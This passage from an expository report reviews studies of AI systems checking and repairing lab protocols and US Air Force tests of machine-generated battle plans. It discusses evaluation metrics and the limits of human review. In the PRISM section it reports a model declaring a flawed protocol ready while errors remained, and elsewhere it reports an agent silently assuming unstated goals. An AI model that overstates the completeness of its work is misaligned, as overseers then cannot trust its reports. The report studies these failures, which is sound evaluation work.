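The test has 2,000 planted errors, 500 of each kind, and 259 real ones from protocols by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Subject experts found and corrected the real errors and were paid $10 for each protocol kept, far less than the tax experts in the Shelter Check study would have charged. A system has to name the kind of error and repair the protocol. Two language-model graders give each repair 2 points if it fully resolves the error, 1 if it has a minor fault and 0 otherwise. The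 average is scaled to a score out of 100.

Li and colleagues also built LabCompiler, a system that runs on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It proposes the smallest repair it can, compares the result with the original to make sure nothing else has changed, and tries again if necessary, up to 12 times. One version can also use notes it made while working through 400 solved examples. Each cell in the table gives the share of errors whose type the system identified correctly, then the repair score.

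| Planted error | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 80%, 39 | 78%, 39 | 94%, 44 |
| Ambiguity | 48%, 27 | 47%, 25 | 64%, 35 |
| Replacement | 73%, 53 | 79%, 61 | 86%, 64 |
| Inconsistency | 48%, 55 | 54%, 56 | 67%, 72 |

Recognizing that a step was missing was much easier than restoring it. GPT-5.6 Sol named 80% of the deletions but fully repaired at most 39% of them. For inconsistencies, the repair scores were higher than the naming scores, probably because the correct number is usually still somewhere in the protocol, while a deleted step or amount has to come from outside it. Consistent with this explanation, LabCompiler's repeated checking raised the repair score over a single attempt by about 10 points for inconsistencies and 9 for replacements, but by only 2 for deletions and 3 for ambiguities.

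The scoring also seems to give no credit for asking questions. A system that notices a missing volume and leaves a question for the scientist earns 0 points because the error remains unresolved, while a lucky guess earns 2. Kalai and colleagues attributed models' tendency to guess to the same incentive. LabCompiler is instructed to leave such gaps for a person when the evidence doesn't settle them, which may have lowered its score.

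On the student protocols, LabCompiler with notes named 77% of the errors and scored 56 for repairs, compared with 78% and 54 on the protocols with planted errors. Planted errors therefore look like a reasonable substitute for real ones, at least for this system. But the experts kept only student protocols with one clear error and a defensible correction, so the test excludes the messiest ones.

Every protocol in both sets contains an error, so the results do not measure how often a system would try to fix a protocol that was already correct.

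### A checker that is 88% accurate

For *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 2,649 short protocols with 11,701 steps, planted errors in about half of them, and left the rest correct. A model reads the purpose of the experiment and the whole protocol, then judges one step at a time. In one example, the correct step matches DNA fragments from a sequencing machine against a draft genome, while the faulty version matches the draft against itself.

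OpenAI's GPT-6-luna judged 88.3% of the steps correctly. It caught 56.6% of the faulty steps (its recall) and wrongly flagged 8.4% of the correct ones. Of the steps it flagged, 41.3% were really faulty (its precision). Shao and colleagues report only these percentages, but together they imply how many steps were faulty. If the faulty share is *s*, then

precision = 0.566*s* ÷ [0.566*s* + 0.084(1 − *s*)]

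This gives a precision of 41.3% when *s* is about 9.4%. The table shows the derived counts for 1,000 steps.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty steps | 53 | 41 | 94 |
| Correct steps | 76 | 830 | 906 |
| Total | 129 | 871 | 1,000 |

GPT-6-luna judged 883 steps correctly. A checker that approved every step would have judged 906 correctly without finding any errors. The false approval rate describes GPT-6-luna's performance better than accuracy does, and it shows that the model approved 43% of the faulty steps.

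The derived share of faulty steps is lower than the 11.5% in the complete test, probably because Shao and colleagues scored the models they reached over the internet only on replies in the required format. On the complete test, a checker that flagged no steps would be 88.5% accurate, still slightly above GPT-6-luna.

GPT-6-luna's flags are still useful. A person who rechecks only the 129 flagged steps reads 13% of the protocol text and finds 53 of the 94 errors, whereas 129 steps chosen at random would contain about 12. The flags are less useful when errors are rarer. If only 1% of steps were faulty and the model's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would catch about 6 errors per 1,000 steps and raise 83 false alarms, and many people would soon stop reading the flags.

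| Checker | Accuracy | Faulty steps caught | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 88.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.0% | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.7% | 59.5% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 88.3% | 56.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 92.8% | 50.6% | 2.7% |
| BioPRM | 95.2% | 70.3% | 1.6% |

Kimi K2.5 has the lowest accuracy in the table but catches more errors than any of the other general-purpose models. Which of these models is best depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false alarm. For an experiment that takes a month, Kimi's extra false alarms might be worth checking.

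BioPRM, Shao and colleagues' checker, is a further-trained version of the small Llama model in the table. The training raised the share of errors it caught from about 10% to 70%. However, its training errors were planted in the same way as the test errors, and nobody has tried it on naturally occurring ones. The general-purpose models were also at a disadvantage because they had to answer with a single digit and no explanation, and the comparison left out the strongest models of the time.

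BioPRM did worst on steps that depend on something earlier steps failed to provide, such as a material that was never prepared or has already been used up. It found and correctly labeled only 49% of these. A reader can more often recognize the other categories, which were wrong operations, materials and settings, from the step itself.

### Keeping track of what is in the tube

To catch a dependency error, a checker has to know what exists after each step. Sequencing protocols are a demanding test of this. Before a machine can read genetic material from cells, a lab converts the material into a "library" of DNA molecules. Each molecule carries short added sequences that the machine needs and barcodes that identify the cell it came from. Software finds the barcodes by their position, so a small mistake in the library's description can make the software read the wrong letters.

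Poon, Goneos and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding*, gave models the documents for published protocols and asked them to reconstruct the final library and every molecule along the way. The task tests reading rather than writing new protocols, but checking a protocol also requires tracking the molecules through each step. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each got the final library exactly right for only three to five of 20 protocols.

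The researchers then took 100 reconstructions, from ten AI systems working on ten protocols each. For each of six kinds of disagreement with the reference, they counted how many reconstructions contained it.

| Disagreement with the reference | Reconstructions affected, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| An intermediate molecule is put together wrongly | 100 |
| Steps are connected wrongly, or the wrong product is kept or discarded | 100 |
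| Information in the documents is missing | 88 |
| The reconstruction adds something the documents do not support | 77 |
| An operation is wrong or acts on the wrong molecule | 24 |
| A DNA strand runs in the wrong direction | 8 |

The systems mostly identified the operations a protocol called for, but they were much less accurate about the molecules those operations produce. The counts of 100 overstate the problem, because one disagreement anywhere in a long protocol is enough for it to be counted, and a wrong molecule can also cause a wrong connection. Some disagreements may be valid descriptions that divide the steps more or less finely than the reference does.

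The models also did part of the test without the documents, given only the name of each protocol. Their descriptions of the final library were closer to the truth on average than with the documents, though only Claude's improvement was clearly more than chance. But the three models together got 8 of 60 libraries exactly right, down from 13 with the documents. A description from memory can look right to a reader and still have a barcode in the wrong place.

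People make these mistakes too. Before the test, Poon and colleagues had an AI agent compare the human-curated reference records with the original documents, and a human expert judged what it found. Of the 69 confirmed problems, 54 were errors by the earlier curators. The original documents can also contain errors. One published protocol omits the first letter of a 58-letter DNA sequence, although the finished library shown elsewhere in the protocol requires it. This is a real example of the kind of inconsistency that Li and colleagues planted.

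### Four stages before a result

A robot needs far more explicit instructions than a person does, which creates more chances for error but also more chances to check. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, describe a system at Argonne National Laboratory that uses staged validation. They tested it mainly on PCR, a routine method of copying DNA, with a commercial kit that makes the copies glow. A plan passes through four stages:

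1. *Written steps.* Language models write the plan in English and revise it up to three times. The researchers compare it with a reference plan that a biologist approved.
2. *Structured instructions.* A model translates the plan into commands for the laboratory's robots. The control software checks that each command is complete and that the robot named in it can perform that action.
3. *Simulation.* A virtual copy of the laboratory runs the commands and stops if robots collide, a plate is missing or an arm cannot reach. (A plate is a tray of small wells that hold the samples.) The model receives a description of the problem and tries again. A person reviews the version that passes.
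4. *Physical run.* The real robots carry out the protocol.

The researchers tested the writing stage in four set-ups, using either detailed or general instructions and either one model working alone or several in separate roles. The first set of robot commands gets a match score of 1 if it is the same as the 18 correct commands.

| Model | Set-ups with a correct written plan, out of 4 | Match score of first robot commands | Simulation runs until one passed |
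|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0.88 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Not tested | 0.82 | 3 |

The first column exaggerates GPT-5's lead because one of its plans served as the reference, which guaranteed it a perfect score in that set-up. Many of the other models' failures were also format errors, such as not wording a step in the required way. But some plans had errors that would affect the experiment, including wrong volumes.

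Models given separate planning and reviewing roles scored higher than under the other arrangement in two of eight comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. These scores do not clearly support Hsu and colleagues' conclusion that separating the roles made most of the other models more accurate.

Every model except GPT-5 wrote commands for the robot arm to put a plate into the thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and later into the plate reader, without first opening either machine. Each command is valid by itself, so a format check doesn't catch the mistake. The failed Blocksworld plan had the same kind of error.

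The simulation detected the error when the arm hit a closed lid. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then corrected it at both machines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected it only at the machine named in the error message, so the next run failed at the other machine. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite misread the first message and added new errors before it produced a version that passed.

That version was still wrong because Flash-Lite had left out the command to peel the seal off the plate. The protocol seals the plate before heating, and the seal has to come off before the plate reader can give a correct measurement. The simulation didn't catch the error because it tracks whether objects collide, and a sealed plate fits into the reader as well as an unsealed one. A human reviewer noticed the missing command, and the model fixed the protocol once told.

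The researchers also tested whether a model could replace the simulation by reviewing its own work. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that ended with two plates in the reader at once. When asked to look for mistakes, it found the conflict and moved one plate to another position, where it blocked the other plate's path. It found and fixed this on the next review, then reported that the protocol was ready. The arm would still have run into closed machines, and some transfers still had a plate facing the wrong way. This test covered only one model and one plan, but the simulation detects the kinds of errors that remained.

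A second protocol, which stains cells so that their parts are visible under a microscope, was a much weaker test. All six models passed the simulation on the first attempt. Most of the difficulty is in adding and washing off liquids in the right order, but the simulation does not model liquids. A pass is informative only if the check covers the part of the plan that is likely to be wrong.

### Valid instructions based on a wrong assumption

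Some errors come from requests that leave something out. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that turns a scientist's request into a protocol for an automated laboratory. Software checks that the devices exist, that no steps depend on each other in a circle, and that the settings are within the allowed ranges. It returns all the errors at once for the agent to correct. In a simulated laboratory that mixes colors, 63 of 65 protocols were right on the first attempt. One of the other two started mixing without fetching a beaker.

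The agent's errors came mainly from assuming things instead of asking. When told to weigh a vial, it assumed that the balance did not need zeroing. The resulting protocol has the right format and every command in it works, but if the empty balance reads 0.2 grams, the recorded weight will be 0.2 grams too high. This doesn't matter to someone who weighs the vial before and after filling it and subtracts one reading from the other, because the error cancels out. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted all ten weighing protocols as correct, although they list the balance among the agent's errors, so protocols with this kind of problem can still count as successes.

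A more serious example came from a request to "optimize crystallization", a way of purifying a compound. The laboratory's own process aims for high yield, high purity and the removal of impurities. The agent's protocol aimed only for high yield. Experiments that followed it could meet that goal while producing a lot of impure crystals.

The researchers attribute this to the open-ended request rather than to a limitation of the agent. That seems too generous, because a planner should recognize when a request is incomplete. In a test of its question-asking tool, the agent did recognize that the request did not name the goals, and it asked the scientist to choose them before it wrote the protocol. It also asked whether to separate a slow calibration step so that the laboratory would not have to repeat it every time.

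Asking the scientist a question at this stage adds little time or expense. Writing a protocol took the agent one to seven minutes on average and cost $0.20 to $1.10, depending on the task. Answering the question takes the scientist perhaps another minute, while a wrong goal could waste the whole series of experiments.

### What only the bench reveals

Hsu and colleagues ran one PCR protocol on the real robots. The wells with the DNA to be copied glowed strongly, the control wells without it stayed dark, and the readings were consistent with those from a scientist who did the experiment by hand. They did not run the staining protocol because the laboratory had no automatic plate washer or suitable microscope.

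Their simulation leaves out the behavior of liquids, chemical reactions and biology. These are the sources of the errors that, for now, only a physical run can reveal:

- A thick liquid clings to the pipette, so the robot delivers less than the protocol says.
- A small sample partly evaporates during a long wait.
- A trace of one sample gets into the next well.
- The reaction does not take place, or the cells do not respond as expected.

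The protocol can be entirely correct as written and still fail for one of these reasons. The inaccurate prediction for ChemCrow's light-absorbing molecule was similar.

We don't know how often such errors survive the earlier stages. LabCompiler, BioPRM and the laboratory agent have been tested only with text, software checks and simulations, and one successful PCR run is not enough to estimate a failure rate. A useful study would run perhaps fifty protocols that had passed simulation and human review, and record which ones failed and why.

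A physical run also needs a way to detect errors. If stray DNA had contaminated the kit, the wells with added DNA would have glowed just as strongly, and the experiment would have looked successful. But the two control wells would also have glowed, revealing the problem. The written plan included those wells from the start, so a reviewer can check for them before the robot runs.

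## US Air Force tests of machine-generated battle plans

A test of planning software needs to measure how well people do on the same problems without it. The US Air Force has made such comparisons since 2025 in a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software companies and a team of military programmers build tools that propose options to battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The scenarios are simulated and the data are unclassified.

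The experiments in 2025 covered three consecutive decisions. DASH-1 dealt with which actions are possible and permitted, DASH-2 with which weapon suits a target, and DASH-3 with complete *courses of action*, the military term for alternative plans to reach the same goal. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official release on DASH-1, describes the basic design. Battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. They decided seven times faster with the software, and its errors were "on par with human error". Practice from the first scenario may explain a little of the gain.

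### Two accounts of DASH-2

In the DASH-2 experiment in July 2025, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team that runs the experiments, gave reporters these figures that September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates a 400-fold difference in options per minute. But Claude said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", so a person would have to check them for the foreseeable future.

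Claude's example in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for cloudy weather. Infrared sensors detect heat, and thick cloud blocks much of it. The weapon may be available and suit the target on a clear day, so checking those points one at a time won't reveal the error. The software left out a condition but invented nothing, so this isn't a hallucination in the usual sense, despite the headline.

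The Air Force's own release, published a few days before Claude spoke, was more positive. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was as accurate as humans, and that in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* includes a fuller statement from Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, which makes clear that both percentages refer to one company's tool. The higher one is an estimate of what the corrected tool would have achieved.

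These accounts differ more in tone than in substance. Software can match human accuracy and still produce many bad plans, because human planners make mistakes too. If 30% of the options from either source would fail, three human options would include about one bad one and ten machine options would include about three, so someone would have three times as many bad options to find. Claude also seems to have counted options that needed only a small change as not yet viable, while the release doesn't define accuracy. The Air Force has not published the human error rate in DASH-2, so outsiders can't check the claim that the software was on par with human planners.

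The cause of the weather errors is also less clear than Claude's example suggests. Claude blamed the two-week deadline, which left no time to build in every check. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then commander of the unit that hosts the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some decisions were inaccurate because the Air Force had not supplied any weather variables, which a human would consider automatically. The graders in Goel's study similarly lacked the call limits. A good tool, though, would report that the weather data was missing.

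### DASH-3 and the human baseline

The US Air Force's DASH-3 test took place in September 2025 with operators from the US, Canada and the UK. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

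The first percentage would be hard to interpret without the second, and the 70% in DASH-2 is hard to interpret because it has no human baseline. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time would be a danger if the staff it assists are wrong 5% of the time, but an improvement if they are wrong half the time. The 48% from DASH-3 can't serve as a baseline for DASH-2 because the task and scenario were different, and a baseline is informative only if people and software face the same problems under the same conditions.

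DASH-3 only partly met this requirement. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said the organizers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems included an unexplained electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators had an hour, worked under deliberately imposed stress and used unfamiliar data instead of their classified systems.

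The human operators and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets on the performance of missiles and jammers. But the company with the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software, while the operators had to remember what they had read. The operators might have scored higher if a colleague had prepared the material equally well for them, or if their crew had included a naval officer or an electronic warfare specialist.

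The 48% is therefore a poor estimate of how well an experienced joint staff would plan, but it may be a fair one for an air crew facing an unfamiliar problem in a hurry, which would happen often in a real war.

The headline figures also compare the best tool with the typical human result. Seven teams built tools, but the Air Force has published a viability figure for only one. Breaking Defense reports that "at least one" beat the humans, so the others may have done better or worse than the operators. Picking the best tool after the test favors the software, but probably not enough to explain the gap. If all seven tools had a true viability rate of 48% and judges scored 30 options from each, the best would score about 60% by luck alone. Luck could produce 97% only if the judges scored very few options.

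The gap matters less to a commander who can recognize a viable plan. If a crew produces three options, as in DASH-2, and each has an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one will be viable 86% of the time. A commander who can't tell which options are viable and picks one at random gets a viable plan only 48% of the time.

### What the Air Force has not published about the judging

Several facts that a reader would need to weigh the 97% are missing from the public record:

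- who judged the options, and whether they knew which came from software
- what made an option "viable" or "tactically valid"
- how many options, problems and crews the percentages cover
- how the other six tools scored
- what kind of software each tool used

An earlier trial suggests that the judges in DASH-3 were the organizers, the operators or both. Henley's *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation* describes this trial of similar tools, held in September 2024. Battle managers examined each tool for two days, and members of the team running the event considered its speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. Completeness meant that the software had not ignored choices that were "physically possible and tactically sound". The Air Force's request for proposals for DASH-3, listed on BidNet Direct, has the same four criteria. Outside judges would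 be more convincing, because the organizers also wrote the model of military decisions on which the tools are based, and the experiments are partly meant to test that model.

Hiding the source of the options would have taken some effort, because a crew under pressure and a program that writes a plan in seconds would probably produce documents that look different. The Air Force could have put all the options into one template, as Si and colleagues did with human and AI research ideas.

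The result could also depend on what the judges counted as "viable". In the DASH-3 release, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the machine's output as "about 80% solutions" that were a good foundation but not perfect. If the judges counted plans like that as viable, the 97% includes some that a person would have to repair before use. The expert in the tax study scored plans that needed such repairs as a 2 rather than a 3.

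Judges can also miss a fault if the scenario gives them no way to see it. The DASH-3 simulation did not fully include weather, so people manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. Henley does not report whether cloud ever affected a weapon's sensor. The 97% figure may therefore be weak evidence about the type of error Claude had described a few months earlier.

It's also unclear how far these results apply to language models. Ohlund said that the team observed no hallucinations in DASH-3 but remained wary of language models not trained on military jargon, which suggests that at least some of the tools used such models. Others may have been conventional programs that search through combinations of aircraft and weapons. Such a program could produce thousands of options an hour and would be unlikely to include a nonexistent missile, but it could easily fail to account for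 the weather. The companies are anonymous, so outsiders can't examine their products to find out which kind they used.

The 97% figure describes options the software generated, but the Air Force intends a person to make the final choice. The request for proposals listed the combined accuracy of the human and machine as one of the main questions for DASH-3. The Air Force has not published the result. The combined accuracy could be higher than 97% if operators discard the bad options, or lower if they prefer a familiar plan that doesn't work.

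### Six thousand options in an hour

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours to read one tool's output. If 70% were valid, 1,800 would be invalid, and even at 90%, 600 would be. According to the request for proposals for DASH-3, there would be more courses of action than people could analyze manually, and one way to display them would be a hypergraph, a diagram in which one link can join several items. This may help people see how the options are related, but it doesn't show whether any would work.

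The tools therefore also rank their options, and the battle manager looks mainly at the top of the list. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes a human "in" the loop, who helps create the decision, from a human "on" the loop, who makes some final decisions while the computer makes and prioritizes all the recommendations.

The ranking is then the main check on most of the options, but the same software writes and ranks them. If it doesn't account for cloud when proposing a weapon, it probably won't when ranking it either. The top ten options may then all fail for the same reason, so a long list offers less protection than it seems to. A validity figure for the top-ranked options would be more useful than one for all 6,000, but the Air Force has not published one.

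According to DefenseScoop, the tools in DASH-2 often gave reasons for their rankings, which made battle managers more confident. Reasons help if they expose a false assumption, such as that the skies are clear. But Wen and colleagues found that people approve wrong answers when the supporting argument is convincing enough.

When many invalid options share a cause, examining a random sample is likely to reveal it. If a single adjustment would have raised validity from 70% to over 90%, more than two-thirds of that tool's invalid options had the same fault, which affected at least one option in five. Someone who carefully examined 20 options chosen at random would have about a 99% chance of finding it. The developers could then correct the software or add a rule that rejects every option with the fault. A sample of 20 would have only about a 10% chance of including a rarer fault that affects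 one option in 200.

Either way, the reviewer has to recognize the fault. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that the software drew attention to space and naval systems that an air crew would not have considered, but admitted lacking the training to make full use of them. Crews are least able to check the software's plans in the areas they know least about, which is also where it helps them most. For example, someone who doesn't know what a particular jammer can do will find it as hard to check a plan that uses the jammer as to write one. In DASH-3, the operators' own plans were viable 48% of the time, and people like them would have to find the bad 3% in the best tool's output.

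Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's command-and-control programs, prefers to limit what the software does. He argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that if each use is narrow, people will still have a good intuition for what the results should look like. Narrow uses would make checking more reliable, but the software would produce fewer of the unfamiliar options that attracted Mucheberger to it.

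### The experiments of 2026

In May 2026, the Air Force ran a broader experiment called MASH, which connected the three decisions from 2025 in one sequence. Tools from different companies handled different steps, so an error in an early step could spoil a later one. If each of the three steps were right 97% of the time and errors were independent, about 9% of the final plans would contain an error.

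In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley calls the operators in MASH "expert evaluators" and reports a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week. One captain said that a week earlier a task had taken the crew 50 minutes to an hour, and that they now had time to do five or six. The release gives no viability rate for the software or the crews. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that the analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions.

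Another DASH, on positioning and supplying forces, followed in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes new software that assessed each run in real time, so operators and developers could immediately compare performance with and without the tools. The software reported "process execution metrics", which the release does not define. The Air Force can now make the comparison with a human baseline more quickly, but it has not published how many of the plans in either 2026 experiment would have worked.
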